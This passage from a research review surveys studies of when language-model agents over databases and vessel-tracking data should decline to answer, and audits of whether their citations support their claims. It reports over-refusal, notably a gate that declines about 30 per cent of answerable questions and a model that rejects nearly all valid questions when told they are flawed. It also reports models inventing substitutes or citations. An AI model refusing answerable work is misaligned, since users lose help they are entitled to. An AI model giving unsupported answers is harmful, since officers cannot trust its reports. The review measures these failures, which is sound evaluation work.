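Their model lists the tables and columns it needs one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers compared its lists with the correct ones and marked the first wrong token in each as a "branching point". They replaced that token with the right one, let the model continue, and marked any further branching points. More than 90 per cent of the faulty lists had only one or two branching points, and correcting them produced the right list.

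A system in use has no correct list to compare with, so it needs another way to detect branching points. The model's own probabilities don't help, because the model gave values close to 1 to both right and wrong tokens. Chen and colleagues instead detected branching points from the model's internal activity. They used conformal methods, which set a threshold from past cases, to guarantee a minimum chance of detection. When the system detects a branching point, it can stop, ask the user to confirm a table or column, or ask for a hint.

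The system chose tables and columns almost perfectly on BIRD, a standard collection of database questions, with human help when needed. A lone officer on a night shift may not know which column is right, so the guarantee is less useful there.

Correct columns also don't ensure a correct query. In a separate comparison, a fairly small model answered 64.5 per cent of BIRD questions correctly when given the whole database description, and 72.4 per cent when given only the correct tables and columns. The other 27.6 per cent went wrong after schema linking, where this method can't catch the error. The licence question poses a further difficulty because a branching point is a departure from the correct list of columns, and that question has no correct list.

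Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, check whether a question is answerable at all before the model writes anything. Their system works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and the database description once, without writing a reply.
2. A small probe reads the activity in one of the model's middle layers.
3. The probe estimates the probability that the question is answerable.
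4. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system declines. Otherwise, the model writes the query.

The probe adds about 2 milliseconds. Training it takes roughly 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one graphics processor, but each new subject area needs its own training.

Ren and colleagues tested the gate with two 8-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions, one of which tested reading comprehension instead of databases. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.5 per cent with one model and 88.8 per cent with the other. DeepSeek-Chat, which they only prompted to judge whether each question was answerable, scored 83.2 per cent. The gate did worst on ambiguous questions, scoring about 80 per cent.

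These averages do not show the high rate of over-refusal on one set, TriageSQL. The gate had a recall of 99.8 per cent there, a precision of 77.2 per cent and an accuracy of 85.0 per cent. If recall means the share of unanswerable questions that the gate caught, as the researchers' discussion suggests, these figures imply that it also declined about 30 per cent of the answerable ones. Lowering the threshold would reduce over-refusal but let more unanswerable questions through.

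The gate also sometimes missed cases in which a column had a similar but wrong meaning, such as "revenue" in place of "gross profit". A registry number in place of a licence is the same kind of mismatch. Like other methods that read a model's internal activity, this gate would work with Shippy only if Ai2 moved to an open model.

### False premises and newer models

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. The researchers tested 16, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Shippy uses. They took 1,800 questions from two standard collections and paired each with a flawed version, with 200 examples for each of nine flaws. Some flawed questions contradict themselves or are ambiguous. Others need a table or column that the researchers removed.

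Each model received all 3,600 questions with each of three prompts. The plain prompt only requested a query. The warning prompt added that the question might contain errors and that the model had to assess its validity. The accusing prompt stated that the question was flawed, which was false for the 1,800 original questions.

In the table, "noticed" is the share of flawed questions in which the model recognised a flaw, and "answered" is the share of original questions for which it wrote a query.

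| Model | Plain: noticed / answered | Warning: noticed / answered | Accusing: noticed / answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% / 98.8% | 57.9% / 96.2% | 89.9% / 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% / 98.4% | 67.3% / 96.9% | 85.3% / 78.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% / 100% | 71.7% / 95.5% | 93.2% / 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% / 100% | 70.6% / 99.5% | 92.3% / 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% / 99.2% | 72.3% / 73.7% | 96.8% / 0.4% |
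| Average of all 16 | 31.9% / 98.8% | 67.2% / 90.3% | 93.1% / 52.3% |

With the plain prompt, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI noticed more of the flaws than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed 49 per cent, the most of any of the 16 models, compared with 28 per cent for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol noticed 42 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did worse than the older V3.2, noticing 25 per cent compared with 42 per cent.

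The results with the accusing prompt show why a test also needs answerable questions. Qwen3.5-397B detected 97 per cent of the flaws but wrote a query for almost none of the valid questions. It mostly responded as if the prompt's claim were true, without checking it.

If officers asked 100 questions, 20 of them flawed, Claude Opus 4.6 with the plain prompt would miss about 14 of the flaws and leave 1 valid question unanswered, based on its measured rates. With the warning, it would miss 8 flaws and leave 3 valid questions unanswered. With the accusing prompt, it would miss 2 flaws and leave 18 valid questions unanswered. For most agencies, the warning would be an obvious improvement on the plain prompt.

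The type of flaw mattered even more than the model. With the warning prompt, the 16 models noticed 97 per cent of questions that contradicted themselves, but only 24 per cent of the ambiguous ones and 19 per cent of those with an unclear intent. An officer is more likely to type a vague question, such as "Fishing activity near the island", than a contradictory one. When the researchers removed a table or column needed for the answer, the models noticed 59 per cent of the time. This is far below the nearly perfect result that Saxer and colleagues report for missing columns, probably partly because a working database with one column removed still has others that look like substitutes.

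Lin and colleagues also examined 8,000 failures. In 73 per cent of them, the model had added an interpretation, value or substitute that neither the question nor the database supported. The sample excluded questions with removed tables or columns, but using a registry number in place of a licence would be the same kind of mistake.

The benchmark fails a model that writes a query for a flawed question, even if the model also points out the flaw. This matters for Claude Opus 5.5, which noticed 67 per cent of the flaws with the warning prompt but scored only 51 out of 100 for withholding the query. For a monitoring agent, a query with a clear caveat can be better than no query, as long as it leaves out the part the data can't answer. In the licence example, it is useful to search for all boats fishing in the reserve, but not for blank registry numbers.

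The models also answered many valid questions wrongly. Lin and colleagues ran the queries that the models wrote for 1,726 of the original questions. With the plain prompt, only 72 per cent returned the same result as the reference query. An agent could therefore abstain on every flawed question and still answer many valid ones wrongly.

### Letting software write the query

One way to reduce such errors is to let the model interpret the question but have ordinary software write the query. Yi Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, tested a system of this kind on an insurance database. (The author's surname is unrelated to the name of the institute Ai2.)

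The model first picks out the important phrases in the question. Software looks them up in a catalogue of approved terms and lists the permitted ways to connect the matching records. The model chooses from this list, but it cannot name a table or column or write any SQL. The software then checks the model's plan, turns it into a query and checks the query against known rules. If either check fails, the system retries at most once before declining to answer.

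The software is meant to prevent errors in how a query connects records. In a tracking system, for example, one table might list vessels and another their detections. A query that joined the two and counted the rows would count a vessel three times if three satellites had detected it. The query would run normally, and the total would look plausible.

Yi Ai ran 38 questions three times each and counted correct answers, refusals and wrong answers separately. The comparison system used the same model but wrote SQL directly from the database description.

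| Outcome of 114 runs | Software writes the query | Model writes the query |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 113 | 78 |
| Refused | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the query ran | 0 | 29 |
| Apparently correct only by coincidence | 0 | 7 |

The comparison was uneven because the system that wrote SQL directly had no way to refuse and no catalogue of approved terms. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the software that wrote the queries. Yi Ai also developed the higher-scoring system while looking at the same benchmark, and excluded six of the 44 questions after seeing the outputs. With all 44 included, that system answered 38 correctly on every run, compared with 22 for the one that wrote SQL directly. The advantage remains large, but nobody has yet tested it on a second database.

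The benchmark is also a weak test of abstention because its questions are supposed to have answers, so the single refusal was an over-refusal. In principle, the system should handle the licence question well, because the lookup should find no approved term for "licence" and report the failure. But if someone had listed "licence" in the catalogue as another name for the registry number, the software would produce the same wrong query every time.

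Ai2 has taken a similar approach with Shippy's command-line tool, although the model still chooses the filters. Its tests could also count declined questions and wrong answers separately, since accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Whether more searching helps

An agent that finds nothing may search again, or turn from its own database to the web. Roy Xie and colleagues tested whether this helps by running nine models, with and without a search tool, on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. On average, the models answered 55.5 per cent of the answerable questions correctly without the tool and 68.8 per cent with it, but the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

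The fall in abstention came mostly from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped by 33 percentage points. When the other eight models could search, their average rate fell only slightly, from 52.7 to 50.2 per cent. In a separate test, o4-mini abstained less often as the researchers allowed it more searches, while its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

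The search results mattered much more. The models abstained on 89 to 99 per cent of the unanswerable questions when every relevant document suggested that the question had no answer, but on only 16 to 20 per cent when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. People seldom write down that something is unknown, so documents suggesting that a question had no answer made up just 13 to 22 per cent of what the searches found.

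The researchers tried adding documents that said a question was unanswerable, but this raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search tool ranked these documents too low. The developer of a monitoring agent can do better by making the query tool attach a coverage record to every result, such as "no radar pass over this area since Tuesday", so that the model doesn't have to find it.

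Adding worked examples of abstention to the prompt also raised the rate from 50.2 to 63.4 per cent for six of the models, but lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points. GPT-4o mini abstained less often after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation. An officer who has had ten good answers in a row may therefore be more likely to get a bad answer if the eleventh question is unanswerable.

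### Whether the reason helps

Some systems divide the work between a main agent and smaller, cheaper ones. If a smaller agent can't do its part, the main agent needs the reason. In the Shopify study, Shuang Xie and colleagues trained the smaller agents to return one of four reasons with a short explanation: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the agent lacks the capability, or another agent should handle it. For the merchant who wanted male customers aged 30 to 50, the smaller agent now reports that it has no gender or age filters. The main agent explains this and suggests other criteria, such as purchases or location.

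The training raised the share of correct responses from the smaller agents from 68.5 to 78.9 per cent. Listing the four reasons in the prompt without training raised it only to 70.5 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from the agent that selects groups of customers, where about 24 per cent of requests required abstention. The share hardly changed for the agent that reports sales figures, where fewer than 2 per cent of requests required it.

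In a trial on 2,000 real requests in June 2026, human experts rated 84 per cent of the whole assistant's responses as successful, compared with 71.5 per cent for the existing version. When the smaller agents abstained, they were right to do so 93 per cent of the time, but they failed to abstain in 30 per cent of the cases where they should have.

These comparisons don't show how much the explanations contributed, because the training taught the agents both to abstain and to give a reason. Testing a version that abstained without explanation would have separated the two effects. Still, a reason is useful to whoever has to act next. An officer can call the licensing office if the reason is "no licence field", or wait if it is "no satellite pass yet".

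This could matter for Ai2's plan to send simple lookups to smaller models. If a small model detects that a lookup needs licence data, it could return the reason to the main model instead of a guess. The Shopify results suggest that Ai2 would have to train the small model to do this, because instructions alone had little effect.

### Answerable today, not tomorrow

The database benchmarks give each question a fixed label, answerable or unanswerable. In live monitoring, the correct label can change while the question and the database fields stay the same.

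Suppose an officer asks each morning, "Was any vessel longer than 25 metres in the reserve at 3 a.m.?" On Monday, a radar satellite passed at 2:58 and detected nothing, so the agent can report that it found no vessel and add that radar misses some. On Tuesday, no satellite passed. The query could return the same empty list as on Monday, but the agent can report only that no vessel was broadcasting, and it has to abstain on vessels that don't broadcast. By Wednesday, a delayed image from another satellite may have made Tuesday's question answerable.

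The nearest equivalent in these tests is Saxer and colleagues' group of ten questions about missing values, where the right column exists but the data are missing from it. The model detected at most half of these, because it saw only the column names, not the data. The exact rate is uncertain with so few questions, but a monitoring agent would have the same difficulty. It can learn from the database description that radar detections exist, but not whether a satellite passed last night.

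Some tests treat questions about live data as unanswerable by definition. Ren and colleagues prompt their models to judge whether questions are answerable, and the prompt classes those that need real-time or dynamic data as unanswerable. That may be reasonable for historical business records, but a monitoring agent trained on such labels would learn to decline many of the questions it is meant to answer. AbstentionBench counts some questions as unanswerable because the answer has changed since the model's training. An agent with access to live data should look up the new answer and state how old it is.

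Testers could record a month of real data and replay it to study how the same question becomes answerable or unanswerable as the available data changes. They would ask the question at different times and, in half the runs, remove a satellite pass or delay part of the data. They could use the log of passes and deliveries to determine which runs had enough data for an answer, so experts wouldn't have to label each one. An agent would fail if it reported "no vessels" with equal confidence whether or not a satellite had passed. A replay would also keep the correct answers fixed between versions of the agent, which Ai2's tests on live data can't do. It would still miss any gap that the log doesn't record, such as a receiver failure that nobody noticed.

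## Tests of question answering over vessel and satellite data

Only a few studies have tested language models on the kind of data that monitoring agents use. In some, the model reads vessel positions directly, as numbers or text. In others, it calls a query tool and sees only the results, as Shippy does. The choice affects which mistakes are likely and how easy they are to find.

### One count, two designs

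The help page for Skylight's earlier chat tool suggests asking, "How many vessels were in the Ghana EEZ yesterday?" Ghana keeps Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) all year, so a time zone mistake would never show up there. Panama is five hours behind UTC. If an officer in Panama asks the same question about Panama's EEZ on 6 October, "yesterday" runs from 05:00 UTC on 5 October to 05:00 UTC on 6 October. Suppose the system holds these invented AIS messages:

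| Time (UTC) | MMSI ends in | Name sent | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Oct, 03:10 | 101 | Alba | Inside the EEZ |
| 5 Oct, 14:00 | 102 | Bruma | Inside the EEZ |
| 5 Oct, 14:06 | 102 | Bruma I | Inside the EEZ |
| 5 Oct, 18:30 | 103 | Cala | 400 metres inside the EEZ |
| 6 Oct, 02:20 | 104 | Duna | Inside the EEZ |

The right answer is three vessels: Bruma, Cala and Duna. Alba sent its message on the evening of 4 October, Panama time.

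A model that reads the messages directly gets coordinates instead of the last column. It has to compare each point with the EEZ boundary, and if nobody supplies the boundary, it has to rely on a rough memory of where Panama's waters end. It could easily put Cala outside the EEZ. It may count five messages instead of three vessels, or count Bruma twice because someone retyped the name. It also has to subtract five hours from every time, and may do so for only some rows.

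A good model could probably handle five rows, but a real EEZ produces far more. If 300 vessels each send one position every ten minutes, they produce 43,200 messages a day. At about 30 tokens each, that is 1.3 million tokens, more than many models can read at once. The developer would have to drop some messages, possibly including the only one from a vessel that briefly crossed a corner of the zone.

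With a query tool, ordinary software counts the vessels. It can count distinct MMSIs, so Bruma is counted once despite having two names, although two vessels that share an MMSI would also count as one. The model can still set the filters wrongly. If it enters 5 October and the tool treats this as a UTC date, the tool returns Alba, Bruma and Cala. The total is still three, so a tester who compared only totals would pass an answer that includes the wrong vessel and leaves out Duna. If the tool also uses a simplified boundary, the fault that Ai2 found in Shippy, it may miss Cala and return two vessels. The model might also search for fishing events instead of vessels and count a boat that fished twice as two.

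The query tool's mistakes are easier to find because a log can record the command it ran. Anyone can check the dates in the command, and running it again on the same data reproduces the error. A model that counts by reading the data provides only a number and any explanation it writes. Neither design can count vessels that broadcast nothing, so either can show at most that, for example, three vessels were broadcasting.

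### Models that read the tracks

Much of the evidence on direct reading comes from forecasting. *Towards Long-Horizon Vessel Trajectory and Destination Forecasting with Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which four small models, with no training for the task, received 60 days of a vessel's positions and speeds, along with wind and wave data, and had to forecast its next 30 days. Most usually produced a complete 30-day schedule in the right format, but the positions were very inaccurate. Models trained on such data made much smaller errors. The test shows that a well-formed answer about a track can still be badly wrong, though counting yesterday's vessels is easier than forecasting a month ahead, and larger models may do better at both.

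*AIS-LLM* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to read ship tracks. On recorded traffic near the Greek port of Piraeus, it used 18 positions, one a minute, to predict the next 24. Its predictions were off by 0.43 nautical miles on average and by 0.91 (about 1.7 kilometres) at the last position, slightly better than the other models in the comparison. It was much weaker at spotting unusual movements. It detected 44 per cent of the anomalies the researchers generated, and about a third of its alerts were false.

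The researchers also split the Piraeus tracks at gaps of more than 30 minutes, filled shorter gaps with points along a straight line, and removed everything within a nautical mile of the coast. This cleaning is reasonable for forecasting, but it would matter for enforcement. A monitoring agent built on such data could not tell an officer about a 20-minute gap, because it would read positions there that no ship had sent.

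The same model writes short briefings, which Park and colleagues scored by their similarity to reference texts. Their published example describes a vessel on a "stable southeastward course" but gives its headings as 330 and then 285 degrees, both of which point north-west. This error would hardly lower a similarity score, since one wrong word changes little in a long paragraph. The briefing also suggests that the vessel is slowing down to enter port. Shippy's standards forbid such guesses about intent.

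A third approach is to turn each track into a written description before giving it to the model. In *A Natural Language-Based Automatic Identification System Trajectory Query Approach*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) used software to divide tracks into stops and movements and replace the numbers with place names, changes of speed and times of day. When a user asks a question, the system finds the descriptions closest to it in meaning, and a model writes an answer from them. The team found this gave more precise and relevant results than the methods they compared it with.

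This suits a request such as "find ships that crossed the Taiwan Strait in the afternoon", but it is a poor way to count. A similarity search returns the closest descriptions, so the total can depend on how many results the developer has set it to return. It can also return near misses when no track fits. A description that says "afternoon" doesn't show which time zone the software used.

### How controllers phrase their questions

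Vessel traffic services are the control rooms that monitor and guide ships in busy ports and straits. *VTS-LLM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built for these rooms that translates questions into SQL. Its database holds AIS positions, the shapes of waterways and records of collision warnings. The test questions ranged from a ship's current speed to which ships would reach port within the hour or were breaking speed rules. Professional controllers advised on the design of the questions.

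The agent runs on GPT-4o. It checks ship and place names against the database, looks up maritime terms and local rules, writes the query in an intermediate notation and then reviews its draft. It scored 77.80 out of 100. GPT-4o without these steps averaged 50.89 over five prompt layouts, and Claude 3.7 averaged 65.23, although both received the same background knowledge in their prompts. Claude's score ranged from 53.39 to 72.41 depending on the layout. Removing the review of the draft lowered the agent's score the most, to 70.22. Sun and colleagues do not break the errors down by type.

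They also wrote each question in three styles: a complete formal sentence, an intermediate style and a short command. The command version of a request for the names and MMSI numbers of ships due in port within half an hour is "Arriving vessel in next 30 min? – list MMSI, name". The agent scored 89.72 on formal questions, 77.80 on the intermediate style and 72.60 on commands. Claude 3.7 fell from 72.72 on formal questions to 49.12 on commands. The researchers consider the command style the most typical of real control rooms. A benchmark containing only formal questions would therefore make an agent look considerably more reliable than its users would find it.

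The scoring formula treats very different mistakes as equal. If T is the set of vessels that should appear and P is the set the agent returns, it simplifies to

score = 100 × (vessels in both T and P) / (size of the larger set)

Suppose four ships are speeding. An agent that lists all four plus four ships that are not speeding scores 50, and so does an agent that lists only two of the speeding ships. The first list wastes the controller's time and may lead to unwarranted radio calls to four crews, while the second leaves two speeding ships unnoticed.

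The formula also cannot score a correct answer of "none". If no ship is speeding, T is empty, and a correct empty list gives zero divided by zero. Yet one of the team's demonstration questions is whether any very large tanker or deep-draught vessel is breaking the navigation rules, and the answer should sometimes be no. Ai2 bars Shippy from making this kind of judgement, whereas this system looks up rule breaches in a database.

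### Live positions at a port

Those tests used a stored database. *AISStream-MCP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead connected GPT-3.5-turbo to a live AIS feed, a database of port information and a memory of the conversation. The baseline system had only the port database. Both systems answered 30 questions: ten about arrival times, ten about anomalies such as leaving a planned route, and ten with follow-ups, such as where a ship is and what its next port will be. Three practitioners with more than ten years' experience and two researchers rated the answers.

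| Measure | Baseline | With live feed and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival times correct | 80% | 90% |
| Anomalies correct | 70% | 85% |
| Multi-turn questions correct | 65% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy, as reported | 75% | 88% |
| Follow-ups consistent with earlier turns | 60% | 85% |
| Average response time | 7.5 s | 4.6 s |

The statistics are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The baseline's scores in the three equal-sized categories average 71.7 per cent, not 75. Chen and colleagues report a test statistic of z = 2.85 for the gain in accuracy, but their formula gives roughly that value only with about 150 answers per system, the number they would get by counting each of five raters' marks on 30 questions separately. Five marks on the same answer are not independent. With 30 answers per system, the formula gives a z of about 1.3, and chance alone would produce a difference that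 large about one time in five. For the follow-up questions, they report a p-value below 0.01, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.02, which is above the 0.0125 threshold they had set to allow for running several tests.

A live feed very probably helps, since old records cannot show where a ship is now. In a separate test on 15 questions, removing only the feed cut accuracy from 88 to 65 per cent. More surprisingly, the baseline scored 80 per cent on arrival times without current positions. Either the marking was lenient or many of the questions did not need live data.

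Another experiment delayed the feed while the system answered five arrival questions. A 30-second delay raised the average error from 5.0 to 35.8 minutes. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 230 metres in 30 seconds, so the delay should have shifted its estimated arrival by roughly half a minute. Something else probably went wrong, which the paper does not explain. If the delay alone did cause the increase, arrival estimates would be useless with satellite AIS, which Skylight's supplier refreshes every five to ten minutes.

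Chen and colleagues describe two failures in detail. In one, a user asked whether a vessel was near a restricted zone, and the vessel's position was exactly on the boundary. The system had no rule for such cases and gave no definite answer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a buffer around the zone, but a vessel could also be exactly on the buffer's edge. Reporting the distance to the boundary and the likely error in the position would be more useful. In the other failure, the system found a ship's speed and a storm forecast but could not work out whether the ship would avoid the storm over the next six hours. Neither question appears in the published list of 30.

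That list does include some good candidates for abstention. One is a request to identify vessels that are not broadcasting AIS. A live AIS feed can reveal ships that have stopped transmitting, but not ships that never started. Another is whether a ship has enough fuel to reach port, but AIS does not record fuel levels. Every question had an expected answer, but Chen and colleagues do not mention "cannot be determined" as the right one for any of them.

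### Choosing the right tool

*GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) uses land data and shows more clearly where agents that use tools fail. It tested nine models on 93 tasks about Spain and Portugal, giving them 16 tools for querying data on soil erosion, land cover and the suitability of land for absorbing carbon dioxide. Software applied up to eight kinds of check to each reply, such as whether the model had called the expected tools and whether its figures were close enough to the reference. A reply passed only if it met every check that applied.

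Claude Sonnet 4 did best, passing 60.8 per cent of the tasks, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 with 56.3 per cent. GPT-4o passed 41.6 per cent, and Gemma-3-27B did worst, with 15.8 per cent. The closed models in the test are all older than the one Shippy uses, so current agents may do better.

Much of the apparent weakness comes from all-or-nothing marking, which fails an answer if it misses any check. The extended October 2026 version of *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top four models met 86 to 90 per cent of the individual checks. If a model met each of a task's four checks 88 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all four in 0.88⁴, or 60 per cent, of attempts. An officer needs the right area, dates and vessels in the same answer, so the all-or-nothing score is closer to what matters in use.

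Missing tool calls caused 68 per cent of the errors, while extracting the wrong data caused 9.7 per cent. On average, the models passed 75 per cent of tasks that depended on earlier turns in a conversation, but 22 per cent of tasks that tested tool selection and 13 per cent of comparison tasks.

One comparison question is whether Murcia or Córdoba is better suited to storing carbon dioxide. The figures are 68.5 and 68.4 per cent, so the right answer is that the two provinces are effectively tied. Every model failed, mostly because it never called the comparison tool. But the check requires that tool, so a model that looked up each province separately and reported both figures correctly would also fail. Some models that didn't call the tool may therefore have answered correctly another way. Others could have answered without any query, which would be far more serious in a monitoring agent.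 The published totals don't separate these cases.

Diaz-Ireland and colleagues still make a good case for fixed tools. They cite UnivEARTH, a benchmark in which models wrote their own code to analyse satellite data. Accuracy was 33 per cent, and 58 per cent of the code failed to run. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the failure rate is consistent with Ai2's experience with the requests that Shippy's early prototypes improvised.

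### Unanswerable questions, live data and operators

An agent for patrol work has to handle questions without answers, data that changes during a shift, and users who know the job. The table shows how far each study tested these conditions.

| Study | Is "cannot be determined" ever the right answer? | Data in the test | Part played by practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTS-LLM | Not in any published example | Stored database | Controllers advised on the questions |
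| AISStream-MCP | Not in any published example | Live feed, with reference answers from past data or experts | Helped design the questions; three of the five raters |
| GeoNatureAgent | In effect, in six of 93 tasks | Fixed maps and statistics | Experts supplied reference answers |
| AIS-LLM | No, it makes forecasts and writes briefings | Recorded tracks | None described |

The accuracy scores for the two vessel systems therefore seem to apply only to questions that have answers. If an agent gets 88 per cent of such questions right but never declines, and 20 per cent of users' questions are unanswerable, only about 70 per cent of its replies will be right. The wrong replies will look as fluent to the agency as the right ones.

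GeoNatureAgent is the exception, with six unsolvable tasks that ask about towns or indicators that don't exist, or request statistics from map layers that the tools can only display. The models can call a tool to reject a task. Six tasks are too few to measure this ability, because an agent that declined all six could still be answering up to 39 per cent of such questions instead of declining them, at the 95 per cent confidence level. These tasks also stay unsolvable, unlike many questions about live data, which may become answerable later.

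Tests on frozen data don't cover late or missing records unless the testers deliberately simulate them. Ai2 also tests Shippy on live data, where the correct answers keep changing. Chen and colleagues took their reference answers from historical data or experts, but don't explain how they kept those answers up to date as the ships moved.

Controllers made the VTS-LLM questions more realistic, and the port specialists and two researchers gave AISStream-MCP an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. A high rating shows that people liked the answers, but an answer could still be rated highly if it left out a vessel that none of the raters knew about. None of the studies reports how often practitioners caught a wrong answer during an ordinary shift.

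This matters most for AISStream-MCP, because it has begun trial operations on a maritime management platform in Xiamen and its developers intend it to support a traffic control zone in Fujian province. Thirty questions are enough to justify a supervised trial, but not to show how often the system will mislead a controller, especially about ships missing from its feed.

A better vessel test could build on the benchmark by Diaz-Ireland and colleagues, which they released as software that other agents can connect to. They designed it so that researchers can replace the tools and tasks with those of another field. A maritime version could replay recorded AIS messages and satellite passes, with questions in the short style that controllers use and far more than six unanswerable questions.

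## Audits of whether citations support the answer

Unlike a tester, an officer on duty has no correct list of vessels to compare with an agent's answer. The officer can check the answer only by following its links, such as those from Shippy's results to Skylight's records. Several research groups have audited how well such links support the statements beside them. Most of these audits cover web pages and medical papers, so they are only indirect evidence about vessel data.

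### Four properties of a citation

Suppose an agent writes that the vessel Estela was inside a reserve at 03:00, and adds a link. A reader who relies on the reply needs four things to be true:

- **Existence:** the link leads to a real record.
- **Support:** the record shows Estela inside the reserve at 03:00.
- **Completeness:** every other claim in the reply that needs a source also has one.
- **Derivation:** the agent really took the position from that record.

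*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) proposes three criteria for citations. The source should support the statement ("correctness"), the statement should be derived from the source ("faithfulness"), and the citation should be useful. In one example, a user asks how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months", the only fact the user wanted.

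Software can check that a cited record exists by opening the link. To check that the record supports the claim, someone has to compare the two. It is harder still to check that the model based its answer on the record, because a model that answers from memory and then finds a matching record produces the same reply as one that read the record first.

A citation can have all four properties and still mislead. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) points out that an answer inherits the unreliability of its sources. If a tanker broadcasts a false AIS position, an agent can cite the record correctly and still report the wrong location. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, recommends also asking whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose. A single AIS position may be enough to plan a patrol route but not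 to accuse a captain.

### Precision and recall for a vessel briefing

Auditors usually measure support and completeness with two ratios from earlier research on question answering. Citation precision is the share of links that support the claim beside them. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a link supporting them. Here is an invented briefing with five claims and four links:

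| Claim | Link | Does the link support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Estela was inside the reserve at 03:00 | A: AIS track | Yes |
| | B: radar detection matched to that track | Yes |
| A classifier labelled its movement as longlining | C: event record | Yes |
| The reserve bans longlining | D: regulation | No, it covers a neighbouring reserve |
| Estela stopped broadcasting for 45 minutes | None | |
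| No other vessel was detected in the reserve | None | |

Three of the four links support their claims, and two of the five claims have a link that supports them:

precision = 3/4 = 75 per cent

recall = 2/5 = 40 per cent

If the agent deleted link D, precision would rise to 100 per cent and recall would stay at 40 per cent. A developer who reported only precision would therefore reward an agent for giving fewer links, much as one who reported only selective risk would reward an agent for answering fewer questions. Both ratios also weight every claim equally, although the officer probably cares more about the ban on longlining than about a second record of Estela's position.

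The last claim is difficult to cite because no single record shows that other vessels were absent. The agent would have to link to its search and to a record of what the sensors covered.

### Three audits of existence and support

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their system, SourceCheckup, used a language model to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Roughly 30 per cent of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. These error rates are approximate, because in the 2024 preprint of this work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time.

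In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested nine public systems that search the web on 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions and 135 came from specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine. Software split each answer into statements and downloaded the sources, and an LLM judge decided whether each source supported each statement. The table gives results for six of the systems as of August 2025. "Deep research" and "Think Deeper" are modes that search for longer before answering.

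| System | Citation precision | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5, web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The right-hand column is more lenient than recall, because a statement passes if any source in the answer's list supports it, even one the answer cites for something else. GPT-5's precision differed by almost 48 points between its two modes, so the software around a model seems to matter a great deal. A developer can't assume that an agent will cite well just because another product using the same model does.

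The exact figures may be unreliable. On 100 test pairs, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. Venkit and colleagues also left out the roughly 15 per cent of links that failed to load, so their precision figures don't measure whether cited pages exist. Their text gives Gemini's precision as 40.3 per cent, ten points lower than in their table.

Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, three or four of which should be accurate. Yet the audit found support for only 2.5 per cent of its relevant statements, or less than one per answer. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations supported statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

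*OpenBioRQ* (2026) used open biomedical research questions to test separately whether citations existed and whether they supported the claim. Almost all the citations existed, except those from GLM-5.1, whose invented citations were mostly clinical trial numbers. Of the 4,649 real citations, 37.4 per cent supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported part of it, and 15.9 per cent led to the wrong paper. Precision is therefore 37 per cent if only full support counts and 84 per cent if partial support also counts. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6 per cent.

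Citations in vessel briefings would often give only partial support. For example, a record that places Estela in the reserve at 02:10 supports only part of the claim that it stayed until 06:40. An auditor has to decide in advance how to mark such a citation, and an agency comparing two agents should check that both audits used the same rule.

### Why error rates differ between audits

Other audits, which use different questions and graders, report quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality.

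*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that the measured rate of unsupported citations rises severalfold if the grader reads only the beginning of a cited passage, because the supporting sentence may come later. The study also set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of easy errors, made by pairing a claim with the wrong passage from the same paper, but only 37 per cent of harder errors that people had labelled. In vessel data, a link to a ship in another ocean would be an easy error, and a link to the right ship an hour too late would be a hard one.

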